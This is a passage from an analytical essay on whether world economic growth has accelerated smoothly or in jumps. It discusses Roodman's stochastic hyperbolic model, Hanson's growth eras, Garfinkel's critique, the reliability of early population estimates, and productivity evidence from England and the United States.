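where z is negative. They did this to reduce the effect of inflation and because economists usually care about relative changes. But it is a much stronger claim about the approach to T than a hyperbola in y. Suppose z = −1, which is close to what they found for the share indices. Whenever the remaining time halves, the logarithm doubles, so the level is squared. An index that stands at 1,000 with 50 years to go reaches a million with 25 years to go and a trillion with 12.5. A hyperbola with B = 1 would reach only 2,000 and then 4,000.

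The fitted exponent also depends on the unit of measurement. With T set to 2050, a curve of this type through the values for the years 1 and 2000 in Roodman's series has an exponent of −0.24 if output is in billions of dollars and −0.06 if it is in dollars. An ordinary hyperbola through the same points has an exponent of −1.66 in either unit, which corresponds to B = 0.60. Good fits to the logarithm of output are therefore evidence of upward curvature on a log plot, but the particular exponent means little.

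The Dow Jones results show how weakly the data determine the date. The three best fits gave 2053, 2046 and 2067, with typical errors of 0.23582, 0.23584 and 0.23644. Johansen and Sornette chose among such fits partly by requiring parameters similar to those from their earlier studies of stock market crashes, which ruled out most of them. Their preferred curve had the index reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 40,000 in 2024.

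### Roodman's model

Roodman set out to combine Kremer's step-by-step predictions with a consistent account of chance. The model describes how output Y changes over an instant dt:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The accelerating term, s·Y^(1+B), represents reinvesting output in whatever makes the economy productive. The term δ·Y allows for a constant rate of growth or decay, such as the loss of knowledge. The last term adds a random shock at every instant. dW is the step of a continuous random walk whose variance equals the time elapsed, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Shocks to output therefore affect later growth, a feedback that Kremer's regression leaves out.

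Most equations of this type have no exact solution, and an analyst has to simulate them. Roodman chose the form of the random term so that a change of variable would make this one solvable. Let X = Y^(−B), the same transformation that turns a hyperbola into a straight line. Then

dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2·a·X)·dW

with

a = σ²·B²/2

b = −B·δ

c = −B·s + σ²·B·(B + 1)/2

The second term in c arises because X is a curved function of Y, so random ups and downs in Y do not cancel out in X. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and financial economists use a version of it to model interest rates. The solution gives the probability distribution of X at any later time, given its current value. Output is infinite when X = 0, so the chance that output becomes infinite by some date is the chance that X has reached zero by then.

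To fit the model, Roodman first uses the formula to calculate the probability density of each observation given the one before it. The formula works equally well for a gap of 5,000 years and a gap of nine. He then combines these densities into a likelihood for the whole series and searches for the values of s, B, δ and σ that maximise it. The 36 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019 provide 35 changes to fit. Because ancient figures are much less certain, the earliest figures count about a third as much as the most recent.

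After 1950, Roodman uses one observation per decade, plus 2019, although annual data exist. Output often falls below its trend in a recession and then recovers, or rises above it and falls back. The model doesn't include these short-term cycles, so fitting it to annual data would make high output appear to reduce later growth and would bias B downward.

The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^(−69). The median date can be checked by hand. With output in billions of 1990 dollars, X in 2019 was 73,640^(−0.55), or about 0.00207. The fitted c reduces X by 0.0000723 a year, and b is too small to matter, so X reaches zero after about 29 years.

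Roodman also tested exponential growth by setting s to zero, which leaves a constant growth rate δ plus shocks. This restriction lowers the likelihood by a factor of about 25 trillion, so the data reject it. But the restricted model fits a single growth rate to 12,000 years. Output grew by about 0.005% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and by more than 3% a year recently, so any reasonable test would reject a constant rate. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether growth has been exponential within shorter periods.

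### Comparing the estimator with least squares

Roodman tested whether the new method improves on Kremer's by generating 10,000 artificial histories from the fitted model, with a true B of 0.552. Each history started with output of $1.6 billion and ran until output reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. Roodman then sampled each one at 36 dates with the same relative spacing as the real data and applied both methods.

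| Method | Average error in B | Standard deviation of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer's least squares | +0.019 | 0.136 |
| Roodman's maximum likelihood | −0.0008 | 0.050 |

Least squares and maximum likelihood are both right, or nearly right, on average, but the least squares estimates vary almost three times as much. The comparison favours maximum likelihood because the artificial data come from the model it assumes. Roodman accepts that theory guaranteed the result and regards the simulation as a measure of how much precision maximum likelihood gains.

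Even so, if the true B were 0.55 and the shocks followed Roodman's model, least squares would hardly ever give Kremer's higher estimate of 1.22, which is about five standard deviations away. Using population instead of output does not explain the gap either, since Roodman's estimate for population is 0.56. The remaining possible explanations are the period covered and the assumptions about errors. Kremer's data start much earlier and stop before most of the slowdown in population growth, and he assumes that shocks to the growth rate are equally large at every level of population.

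### Other starting dates and other series

Roodman fitted the model to several versions of the data. Standard errors are in brackets. Each date is the median date at which projected output becomes infinite, starting from 2019.

| Series | Start | Data after 1950 | B | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| GWP | 1 million BCE | Every decade | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
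| GWP | 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| GWP | 10,000 BCE | Every decade | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
| World population | 10,000 BCE | Every decade | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 |
| GWP per person | 10,000 BCE | Every decade | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 |
| French GDP per person | 10,000 BCE | Every decade | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 |

For GWP, B is clearly above zero in every version, but it varies from 0.43 to 0.63, a range of about four standard errors, so the reported standard error understates the real uncertainty. Switching between annual data and one observation per decade changes B by more than 0.1 and the date by about two decades.

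The million-year version of the model implies a 98% chance that an economy starting from the output of 1 million BCE dwindles forever. Humanity may have been very lucky, since only a lucky species would have descendants around to fit such models. Roodman also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the model is badly incomplete over so long a period. Language developed only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and it probably changed how quickly inventions could spread. This is one reason Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE.

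The French series, a rough measure of the frontier economy, gives much weaker support for acceleration. It has 21 observations, and the two earliest are world averages. Allowing acceleration makes the data about 18 times as probable, compared with trillions of times for GWP. The fitted curve also reproduces history very badly. When it starts from income in 10,000 BCE, the median date at which income becomes infinite is 6674 BCE. Income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose quickly within a few centuries, and a single equation in one variable cannot easily produce both. Steady growth in rich countries since industrialisation also fits the model poorly.

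Errors in the ancient data could also affect the results. Roodman checked this by multiplying the earliest output figures by 2.7 and later ones by progressively less, and then by dividing them in the same way. Multiplying gave a B of 0.62 and a median date of 2043, while dividing gave 0.49 and 2050. This check covers errors that all go in the same direction, but not errors that differ from one date to the next.

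Adding recent data had a larger effect. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, B was 0.60 and the median predicted date of infinite output was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data lowered B to 0.55 and delayed the predicted date by 16 years, to 2047. The date receded in much the same way in the earlier fits to population.

### Where the model fails its own test

Researchers can test a model that gives a probability distribution for each observation. For every date, they calculate the percentile at which actual output falls in the distribution the model predicted from earlier data. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high percentile at one date should not make a high one at the next date more likely.

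For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier observations and then checked where actual output fell in the predicted distribution. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier rapid growth. If the model were right, the chance that any three given observations would all be above the 90th percentile is one in a thousand. The four values since 1990 were all low. In the preferred fit to the whole series, neighbouring percentiles are also related (p = 0.007 in a formal test). The percentiles do pass a test of whether they are evenly spread, though Roodman notes that this may only be because there are so few of them.

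The next table compares the fitted equation's predictions with actual growth. The predicted rate is s·Y^B at the start of each period, using Roodman's estimates, and the actual rate is the yearly average over the period.

| Period | Predicted growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1700 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
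| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Growth was well above the equation's predictions from the late nineteenth century until the 1970s and then fell below them. By 2019 the equation implied growth of about 7% a year, while output actually grew by 2.9%. This gap explains why the median date for infinite output is as early as 2047. If B is 0.55 but the economy starts from its actual growth rate of about 3%, the formula 1/(B·g) gives 61 years, which puts infinite output at about 2080.

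The random term makes this failure look milder than it is. Roodman chose its form to get an exact solution, and he warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been. With the fitted parameters, a typical yearly shock is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and 10% in 2019. Actual world output has been far steadier, with yearly growth staying between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1951 to 2019.

Starting from output in 2010, the model's median forecast for 2019 is about $94 trillion, while actual output was $74 trillion. This shortfall is less than one standard deviation with shocks of 10% a year, but would be about four standard deviations with shocks of 2% a year.

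### A good fit with an impossible forecast

Output can't become infinite, so the equation has to fail at some point. Roodman shows how this could happen without changing the earlier path much. In one simulation, the economy combines people, capital, skills and technology with natural resources, which renew slowly and are used up by production. Output accelerates over many centuries and then takes off. The boom quickly exhausts the resources, and output collapses to zero. An analyst with data only from before the boom could fit a hyperbola to this economy and would have no way to foresee the collapse. A good fit is therefore a poor reason to expect that growth will keep accelerating, although the forecast of infinite output isn't evidence against past acceleration either.

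Economic theory offers some support for the accelerating part of the equation. Roodman gives an example in which an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In one generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Twice as much labour, capital and skill doubles output, and the doubled technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation adds four units of each input instead of one. Every input triples, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36.

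Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates regardless of output. This assumption produces steady growth but doesn't explain it. But fitting a curve to total output doesn't test Roodman's mechanism.

The estimate of B is best read as an average over 12,000 years, and the recent record suggests that the relationship has not held for some time. World output grew by 5.0% a year in the 1960s. Between 1970 and 2019 it rose more than fivefold, which with B = 0.55 should have multiplied the growth rate by about 2.5, but growth fell to 3.6% a year in the 2010s. The fitted equation implies a rise of about 4 percentage points over those five decades. With yearly shocks of 2%, a regression on 50 years of data has a 90% chance of detecting a rise of 3.2 points, so random variation is unlikely to have hidden an acceleration that large.

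Roodman replies that it is hard to tell a permanent slowdown from a pause of a century or so, and that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. In at least one long pause, between 4000 and 1000 BCE, estimated output rose almost eightfold while its growth rate stayed at about 0.07% a year. The growth rate then doubled to about 0.14% over the next 800 years. These figures rest on very rough population estimates, but if they are right, output has grown fivefold without acceleration before, and acceleration then resumed. A long period at one growth rate followed by a faster one would also appear in the data if growth had risen in a few jumps instead of continuously.

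## Smooth acceleration or a few jumps between steady rates

The rival view is that history consists of a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate, and that growth speeds up only in the transitions between eras. If so, the rise in the growth rate since 10,000 BCE comes from one or two changes in how people live, and there is no upward trend in the growth rate between those changes to extrapolate.

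### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output as a sum of exponentials:

Y(t) = A1·2^(t/D1) + A2·2^(t/D2) + A3·2^(t/D3) + A4·2^(t/D4)

Each term stands for a part of the economy that doubles every D years, and A sets its size at the starting date. A new part is negligible at first, grows faster than the rest and eventually makes up most of the total. The economist Robin Hanson fitted the four terms to 54 estimates of output from 2 million BCE to 2000 CE.

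| Era | Doubling time | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson found no natural meaning for the 58-year term. It seems to be there because a sum of the other three would switch from farming to industry too abruptly.

The sum's average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The sum has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three, but the extra ones alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The error model matters more. Hanson fitted the levels by least squares, which treats every deviation as temporary, although the main deviations lasted 500 to 1,500 years. A hyperbola with B = 1 that reaches infinity in 2004 also implies growth of 25% a year in 2000. The comparison is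 therefore evidence against that particular hyperbola, but much weaker evidence against a model like Roodman's, in which shocks persist.

When Hanson also refitted the model to the data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000. Output actually grew 37-fold. The forecast is impressive, though Hanson already knew how the twentieth century had turned out when he chose the form of the model.

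### Why steady parts make an accelerating whole

Any sum of exponentials with different growth rates accelerates. Let w_i be the share of part i in total output and g_i its constant growth rate. The total grows at the weighted average rate:

g = Σ w_i·g_i

A part that outgrows the total gains share, and one that lags loses it:

dw_i/dt = w_i·(g_i − g)

The growth rate of the total therefore changes by

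dg/dt = Σ w_i·(g_i − g)·g_i = Σ w_i·(g_i − g)²

The last step works because the weighted deviations from the average sum to zero. The right-hand side is the variance of the parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares, which is positive whenever any two parts grow at different rates.

Suppose 90% of an economy grows at 2% a year and 10% grows at 20%. The total grows at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8%. The variance of the growth rates, weighted by share, is 0.9 × 1.8² + 0.1 × 16.2² = 29.2 in squared percentage points, so the total's growth rate is rising by about 0.29 points a year, even though each part grows at a constant rate. The table shows this economy over time. Its last column gives the scale effect B that an analyst would infer from the total alone, using the rule that hyperbolic growth rates rise by B·g² a year.

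| Year | Share of the fast part | Growth of the total | Yearly rise in growth, in points | Apparent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.8% | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 50% | 11.0% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 24 | 90% | 18.2% | 0.29 | 0.09 |

At the start, the economy's apparent B is higher than any estimate for world output. But its growth can never exceed 20%, and the apparent B falls towards zero as the fast part makes up more of the economy. A positive B measured during such a transition is not evidence of what happens afterwards.

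The result requires that the parts simply add up. Hanson's preferred version relaxes this with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old part of the economy and y is the new part. The same derivation gives dg/dt = a × variance, with the shares now based on x^a and y^a, so the exponent a sets the speed of the transition. When a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. When a is negative, production requires both parts, and growth slows towards the rate of the slower part.

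This formula with three eras fits slightly better than the plain sum did with four. The doubling times of the three eras are 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, and a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and only 0.094 for the switch to industry. With these values, the weight of industry takes more than 400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, from roughly 1800 to 2230. Hanson's preferred model therefore also describes a gradual acceleration over the only period with good data, and the "jump" is visible only on a scale of millennia.

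Both versions have predicted growth passably well since publication. Hanson's estimates imply growth in the 2010s of about 4.5% a year in the plain sum and 5.4% in the three-era version, compared with actual growth of 3.6%. Hanson used the De Long series that includes the extra quadrupling for better goods, and a similar adjustment would raise the 3.6% to about 4.3%.

### Garfinkel's test of the hyperbola

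In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) asks whether growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. The paper tests the hypothesis that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1) from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel's alternative is a single transition from slow to fast growth over a few centuries.

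Growth is much faster now than in 1500 on both accounts, so a regression on the whole record can't distinguish between them. If population had not grown before 1700 and had grown at a steady 2% ever since, the regression would still give a B well above zero. Garfinkel therefore ran a regression like Kremer's on population from 10,000 BCE, adding the later observations one at a time. B did not become significantly greater than zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

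If each observation is weighted by the number of years it covers, B is significantly above zero for most of the period, though still below 1. But this result depends on one observation, the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without it, B is again indistinguishable from zero until around the Industrial Revolution.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel tested the wrong value. Acceleration only requires B to be above zero, so rejecting B = 1 does not refute the main claim. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 is the more important hypothesis. The interval for B from data up to 1700 excludes Kremer's 1.22, but it includes both zero, which would mean no acceleration, and values just below Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

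Roodman also objects to the example of zero growth followed by 2% growth, because a hyperbola fitted to such data would leave long runs of errors with the same sign, which a proper check of the residuals would expose. This is a fair point about method, but Roodman's own fit to world output also has correlated errors, and Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

### Where the early figures come from

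All these regressions treat the early figures as measurements, but most are estimates. De Long's early output figures, like Roodman's, come largely from population estimates, so errors in those estimates also affect the output figures.

Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six sets of world population estimates and concluded that very few, if any, are independent. Most authors make small changes to earlier figures, which were adjusted from older ones. Many rely on the atlas by McEvedy and Jones that Kremer used. For dates before 10,000 BCE, the atlas bases its estimate partly on how densely gorillas live today. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE back to a single speculative paragraph.

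Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how McEvedy and Jones filled gaps in the population data. For 35% of countries they used the same growth rate between the years 1 and 1000. Their figures for Austria rise by exactly 250,000 people every half-century from 1650 to 1800. They give totals for Germany before the late Middle Ages, though they wrote that there are "almost no data" for that period. In other places they seem to have judged what kind of economy a country had and then assigned the population it could support. An economist who uses such a figure as evidence about the economy is partly relying on McEvedy and Jones's judgement of that same economy.

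The world population estimate for the year 1 is the most damaging case for growth tests. McEvedy and Jones defended a low figure because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Guinnane notes that they apparently wanted population to grow at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. A test that finds steady growth in these centuries may therefore only be recovering their assumption. This weakens both Garfinkel's regression as evidence against acceleration and Kremer's as evidence for it.

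The evidence for acceleration before 1500 depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. The atlas puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth averaged 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.061% after it, a clear acceleration. If the true figure for the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends continuous acceleration, agrees that the error could easily be that large, and that without this comparison little evidence remains about acceleration between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

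### Evidence from radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists also make rough estimates of relative population from the number of radiocarbon dates from each period, because larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material. They add up the probability distributions of all the dates and correct for the greater loss of older material.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimated population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were adopting farming grew at the same rate within the margin of error. Over any single century, the population could grow or shrink more than ten times as fast as the long-term average.

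At 0.041% a year, a population grows about 17-fold in 7,000 years. If its growth rate had depended on its size with B = 0.55, the rate would have risen almost fivefold over that time. Zahid and colleagues instead describe a constant rate, but they did not fit a hyperbola for comparison. The result also fits poorly with Hanson's eras, because this foraging population grew more than a hundred times as fast as his hunting-era rate and about half as fast as his farming-era rate.

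If the world had roughly 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, growth can't have stayed at 0.04% a year until the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, the population would have reached only about 450 million by 1800, when it was about a billion. This calculation doesn't show whether the growth rate rose gradually before 1800.

Regional studies seem to show jumps. The graphs Garfinkel reviewed mostly show short bursts of growth followed by level or falling population. Archaeologists often link these bursts to the start of intensive farming. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, found a major break in each of eight regions. The breaks range from about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East to 2,300 years ago in Australia, with Europe's at 6,400. Within each expansion, growth came in five to ten waves, each speeding up and then slowing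 down.

But the break test is weak evidence for jumps. Lima and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the level of the series, joined at the date that fit best. Steady exponential growth also curves upward when plotted in levels, so it too would produce a break. Christiano worries more generally that when people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind, so a new way of life could look like a burst of population growth. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are useless for this question.

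### Which account starts ahead

If the data don't settle the question, prior plausibility matters more, and Christiano argues that it favours continuous acceleration. An account with three exponentials has more adjustable numbers, and its initial probability is spread over all their possible values, so any particular version starts out less probable. Christiano adds that people take the three eras seriously mainly because of a traditional belief in agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that this belief rests on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects.

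This argument depends on the period under study. A hyperbola needs fewer parameters than three exponentials to explain the whole record. But a single exponential is simpler still for the years before 1700 alone, and Garfinkel's regression gives no strong reason to abandon it.

Garfinkel answers that simplicity should not outweigh what historians know about how these economies worked. Farming societies grew mainly by clearing land and spreading crops, and they got almost all their energy from plants and animals, whereas industrial economies burn fossil fuels and do organised research. China had perhaps 30 times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, but the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, which is odd if the number of people determines the pace of invention. Christiano replies that a lead of a few centuries is within the randomness of any realistic model. Roodman's model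 is consistent with this, since Garfinkel reports that about a quarter of its simulated histories take off before the year 1. But a model that allows so much variation is very hard to refute with historical cases.

The account with separate eras also has a theoretical weakness. Roodman points out that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that every later revolution was already under way at the start. Hanson's industrial term doubles every 15 years. Traced backwards, it falls below one person's subsistence income by about 1450, so it can't describe a real sector before then. Hanson suggests instead that a new way of growing becomes possible only once the economy reaches some minimum size, and Garfinkel notes that economists have built formal models with such thresholds.

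### From past jumps to the next one

Even if past growth came in jumps between steady rates, it may not stay at its current rate. In Hanson's three-era version, the economy grew about 150 times as fast in the industrial era as in the farming era, and about 240 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era. The hunting economy, in turn, grew about 160 times as fast as animal brains had grown before it. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought such a transition likely within the next century.

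The apparent precision comes from the choice of model. The plain sum of four exponentials gives a next doubling time between 18 days and four years. The timing of the next transition is just as uncertain. If the industrial era multiplied output by as much as the earlier economic eras did, the three-era version puts it in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings of the dominant term instead gives 2067 or 2075.

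If the pattern of jumps continued indefinitely, growth would be hyperbolic overall. In Hanson's estimates, output doubles about eight times per era, and the growth rate then doubles seven or eight times at the next transition, so the growth rate rises with output at an average B of about 0.9. An era with two-week doublings would last four months, and the next, with doublings of about two hours, would last less than a day. The eras shorten so fast that their total length is finite. Roodman made this point in reply to Garfinkel. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* likewise concludes that a future explosion remains plausible on either reading, though the case is somewhat weaker with separate eras.

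The economist Benjamin Jones objects to using past ratios of growth rates to predict future ones, because the ratio depends on which early rate one picks. Some forecasters reason that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so it could rise tenfold again, to 30%. But if the starting rate is 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it is zero, the ratio is infinite, which would "justify" a forecast of any size. In every case, growth has risen by about 3 percentage points. Jones concludes that history shows growth can rise by 3 points, and that nothing like a rise of 27 points has ever happened.

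Tom Davidson, whose forecast Jones was reviewing, replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%, because until then growth had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points. Davidson would also count only rates that lasted for several doublings, which rules out arbitrarily low starting points. A small past increase therefore does not prove that there is a ceiling. But his reply does not justify the specific figure of ten, and he accepts that the size of the ratio is sensitive to the early data.

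Hanson's forecast is especially vulnerable to this objection. His growth rate for the hunting era depends largely on two genetic estimates of population, for 2 million and 750,000 BCE. If we use the radiocarbon figure for foragers instead, the increase in growth rate from hunting to farming shrinks from 240-fold to about twofold. That would leave only one large economic jump and a comparison with animal brains, which is too little evidence to estimate the size of the next jump.

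### What would settle it

Good population figures for the middle of the farming era would help most. If the atlas totals of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500 are right, steady growth between those dates implies about 230 million people in the year 1, while hyperbolic growth with B = 0.55 implies only about 77 million. Lasting shocks would make this threefold difference less conclusive, but a count accurate to within a fifth would still be strong evidence. The atlas figure for that year, 170 million, is closer to the steady path, but McEvedy and Jones defended it by its fit to an exponential curve.

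A series of such counts could also show whether the growth rate stayed constant for thousands of years while population multiplied, or rose gradually with it. Radiocarbon dates can support this test for single regions. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* compares growth models while allowing for dating errors and small samples, and finds that population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed considerably about 100 years after rice farming arrived. But radiocarbon dates show only relative changes in population, and researchers need the number of people in each region to add regions together.

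Adding regions together would also hide the jumps. If each region switched quickly from one steady growth rate to another, but thousands of years apart, the variance result implies that the world total would accelerate smoothly. The same applies after 1500, when the data improve, because countries industrialised at different times. Both accounts therefore predict a smooth rise in world output, and the better test is whether growth kept accelerating within the countries that industrialised first.

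## Productivity in the leading economies since industrialisation

England industrialised first, and its wage and population records go back far enough to show when growth began. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses them to estimate total factor productivity (TFP) from 1250 to 1870.

### England from 1250 to 1870

On a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less output than the last. Wages therefore fall as population grows, unless productivity rises. In logarithms:

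w = constant + a − α·l

Here w is the real wage, l is the number of workers, a is productivity, and α is the slope of the demand for labour. Anyone who knows α can calculate productivity from wages and population. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had capped wages, and found α = 0.70. At that value, doubling the population cuts wages by 38% if productivity stays the same. If wages hold steady while the population doubles, productivity must have risen by 62%.

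In 1630 England had almost exactly the same wages and population as in 1300, so productivity can hardly have changed in between. After that, wages and population rose together. Bouscasse and colleagues use a model in which productivity growth can change at two dates. They estimate the first from the data, somewhere between 1550 and 1800, and fix the second at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution. The most likely first date is 1600, though the simplest version of the model gives only a 60% probability that the change came before 1640.

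The rates depend heavily on what the model includes. The table gives average productivity growth per decade.

| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and population only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital included | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital included, land becoming less important | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Energy from coal rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1850, replacing power from firewood, animals and people, all of which needed land. Rents rose only modestly even though labour and capital grew very fast, which suggests that land was becoming less of a constraint. Output growth accelerated either way, but in this version the changing role of land explains much of the acceleration and productivity explains less. The second increase is also less certain, because the 95% intervals for the last two periods, 1% to 4%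 and 3% to 8%, overlap.

An estimate of zero growth before 1600 doesn't rule out a very slow acceleration. Kremer's population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well within the margin of error. The model also allows only steady growth rates separated by jumps, so its fit to the data is little evidence of whether growth rose smoothly after 1600.

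The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated English productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. But Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the difference to an error that creates a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550 in Clark's best-known series. For the years before 1540, they also used the population trend in the underlying village and manor records instead of Clark's finished population series, because that series assumed a path for productivity.

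### The United States since 1870

Most tests for the period after 1870 use output per person in the United States. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Charles Jones (1995) imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US output per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast would have been only about 5% too high. If the growth rate had instead started at 1.81% in 1929, the average of the previous half-century, and then risen in proportion to output per person raised to the power B = 0.55, output per person in 1987 would have been about 68% above the line.

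Four formal tests on growth rates from 1880 to 1987 gave the same answer:

- A regression of the growth rate on the date found a rise of 0.013 percentage points per decade, about a tenth of its standard error.
- A search for a single lasting change in average growth, at any date from 1896 to 1970, found nothing significant.
- Average growth in 1950–1987 was only 0.1 points higher than in 1880–1929.
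- A test of whether changes in the growth rate last forever rejected that idea strongly. About a quarter of any deviation carried over to the next year.

The first three tests have constant growth as their null hypothesis, and they could have missed a large change. The 95% interval for the trend runs from −0.25 to +0.28 percentage points per decade, so over the 107 years the growth rate could have fallen by 2.7 points or risen by 3. The interval for the difference between the two periods is also wide, from −1.7 to +1.9 points. The last test rules out only a growth rate that wanders without returning to its average. A slow, steady rise would be small compared with the yearly swings, and the test could easily miss it.

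The accuracy of the 1929 forecast is more informative, but it depends partly on the end date. A forecast for 1933, at the bottom of the Depression, would have been far too high. The standard error of Jones's trend implies yearly shocks of about 4.3%, which are this large because the period includes the Great Depression and two world wars. If shocks of that size had been permanent, output would typically have ended up about a third above or below the trend after 58 years. Either the economy mostly returned to its old path after each shock, or output happened to be close to the trend in 1987.

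If shocks do fade, the level of output is more informative than yearly growth rates. If growth rose by one percentage point over the 107 years, output at the midpoint would be about 13% below a straight line joining the two ends on a log plot. But the midpoint is 1933, when output was far below that line anyway.

*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) compared growth over several later periods. The table combines the figures from both papers with official national accounts for the latest decade.

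| Period | Average yearly growth of US output per person |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.75% |
| 1929–1987 | 1.75% |
| 1950–1994 | 1.95% |
| 1950s and 1960s | 2.20% |
| 1970 to the mid-1990s | 1.74% |
| 2014–2024 | about 1.8% |

Output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. If it had grown by a constant amount each year, its percentage growth rate would have fallen about 17-fold. That did not happen, so growth in output per person was not additive over the whole period, although TFP growth could still be. With B = 0.55, the growth rate of output per person would have risen almost fivefold, and it clearly did not.

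One or two more years of data can't change this result much. With yearly shocks of 2%, a two-year average has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Even growth of 4% in both 2025 and 2026 would be within two standard errors of the old trend, so any boost from AI would have to be very large or last many years to be detectable in this series.

### Other countries and tests for breaks

Jones also tested 14 other rich countries from 1900 to 1987. The estimated trend in the growth rate was positive in all 14, but only Japan's was even marginally significant. These results are weaker evidence of rising growth than 14 independent results would be, because most of the countries went through the same wars and post-war boom. When Jones started in 1950 instead, the trend was negative in 11 of the 14, and significantly so in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Jones attributes this to countries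 with ruined factories and buildings growing unusually fast while they rebuilt, then slowing down.

Other economists have looked for structural breaks. An early study by Dan Ben-David and David Papell allowed each country one break, and most of the breaks it found coincided with the wars or the Depression. In *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth* (2001), Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell allowed two, so that they could also detect a post-war slowdown. They used total output and output per person in 16 countries, with data starting between 1860 and 1900 and ending in 1989. They tested the null hypothesis that shocks last forever and the trend never breaks against the alternative that shocks fade and the trend breaks twice. For every possible pair of break dates, they measured how strongly output returned to the broken trend, and they kept the pair that gave the strongest evidence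 against the null. To allow for this search, they set a stricter threshold by running the same search on 5,000 simulated series without breaks.

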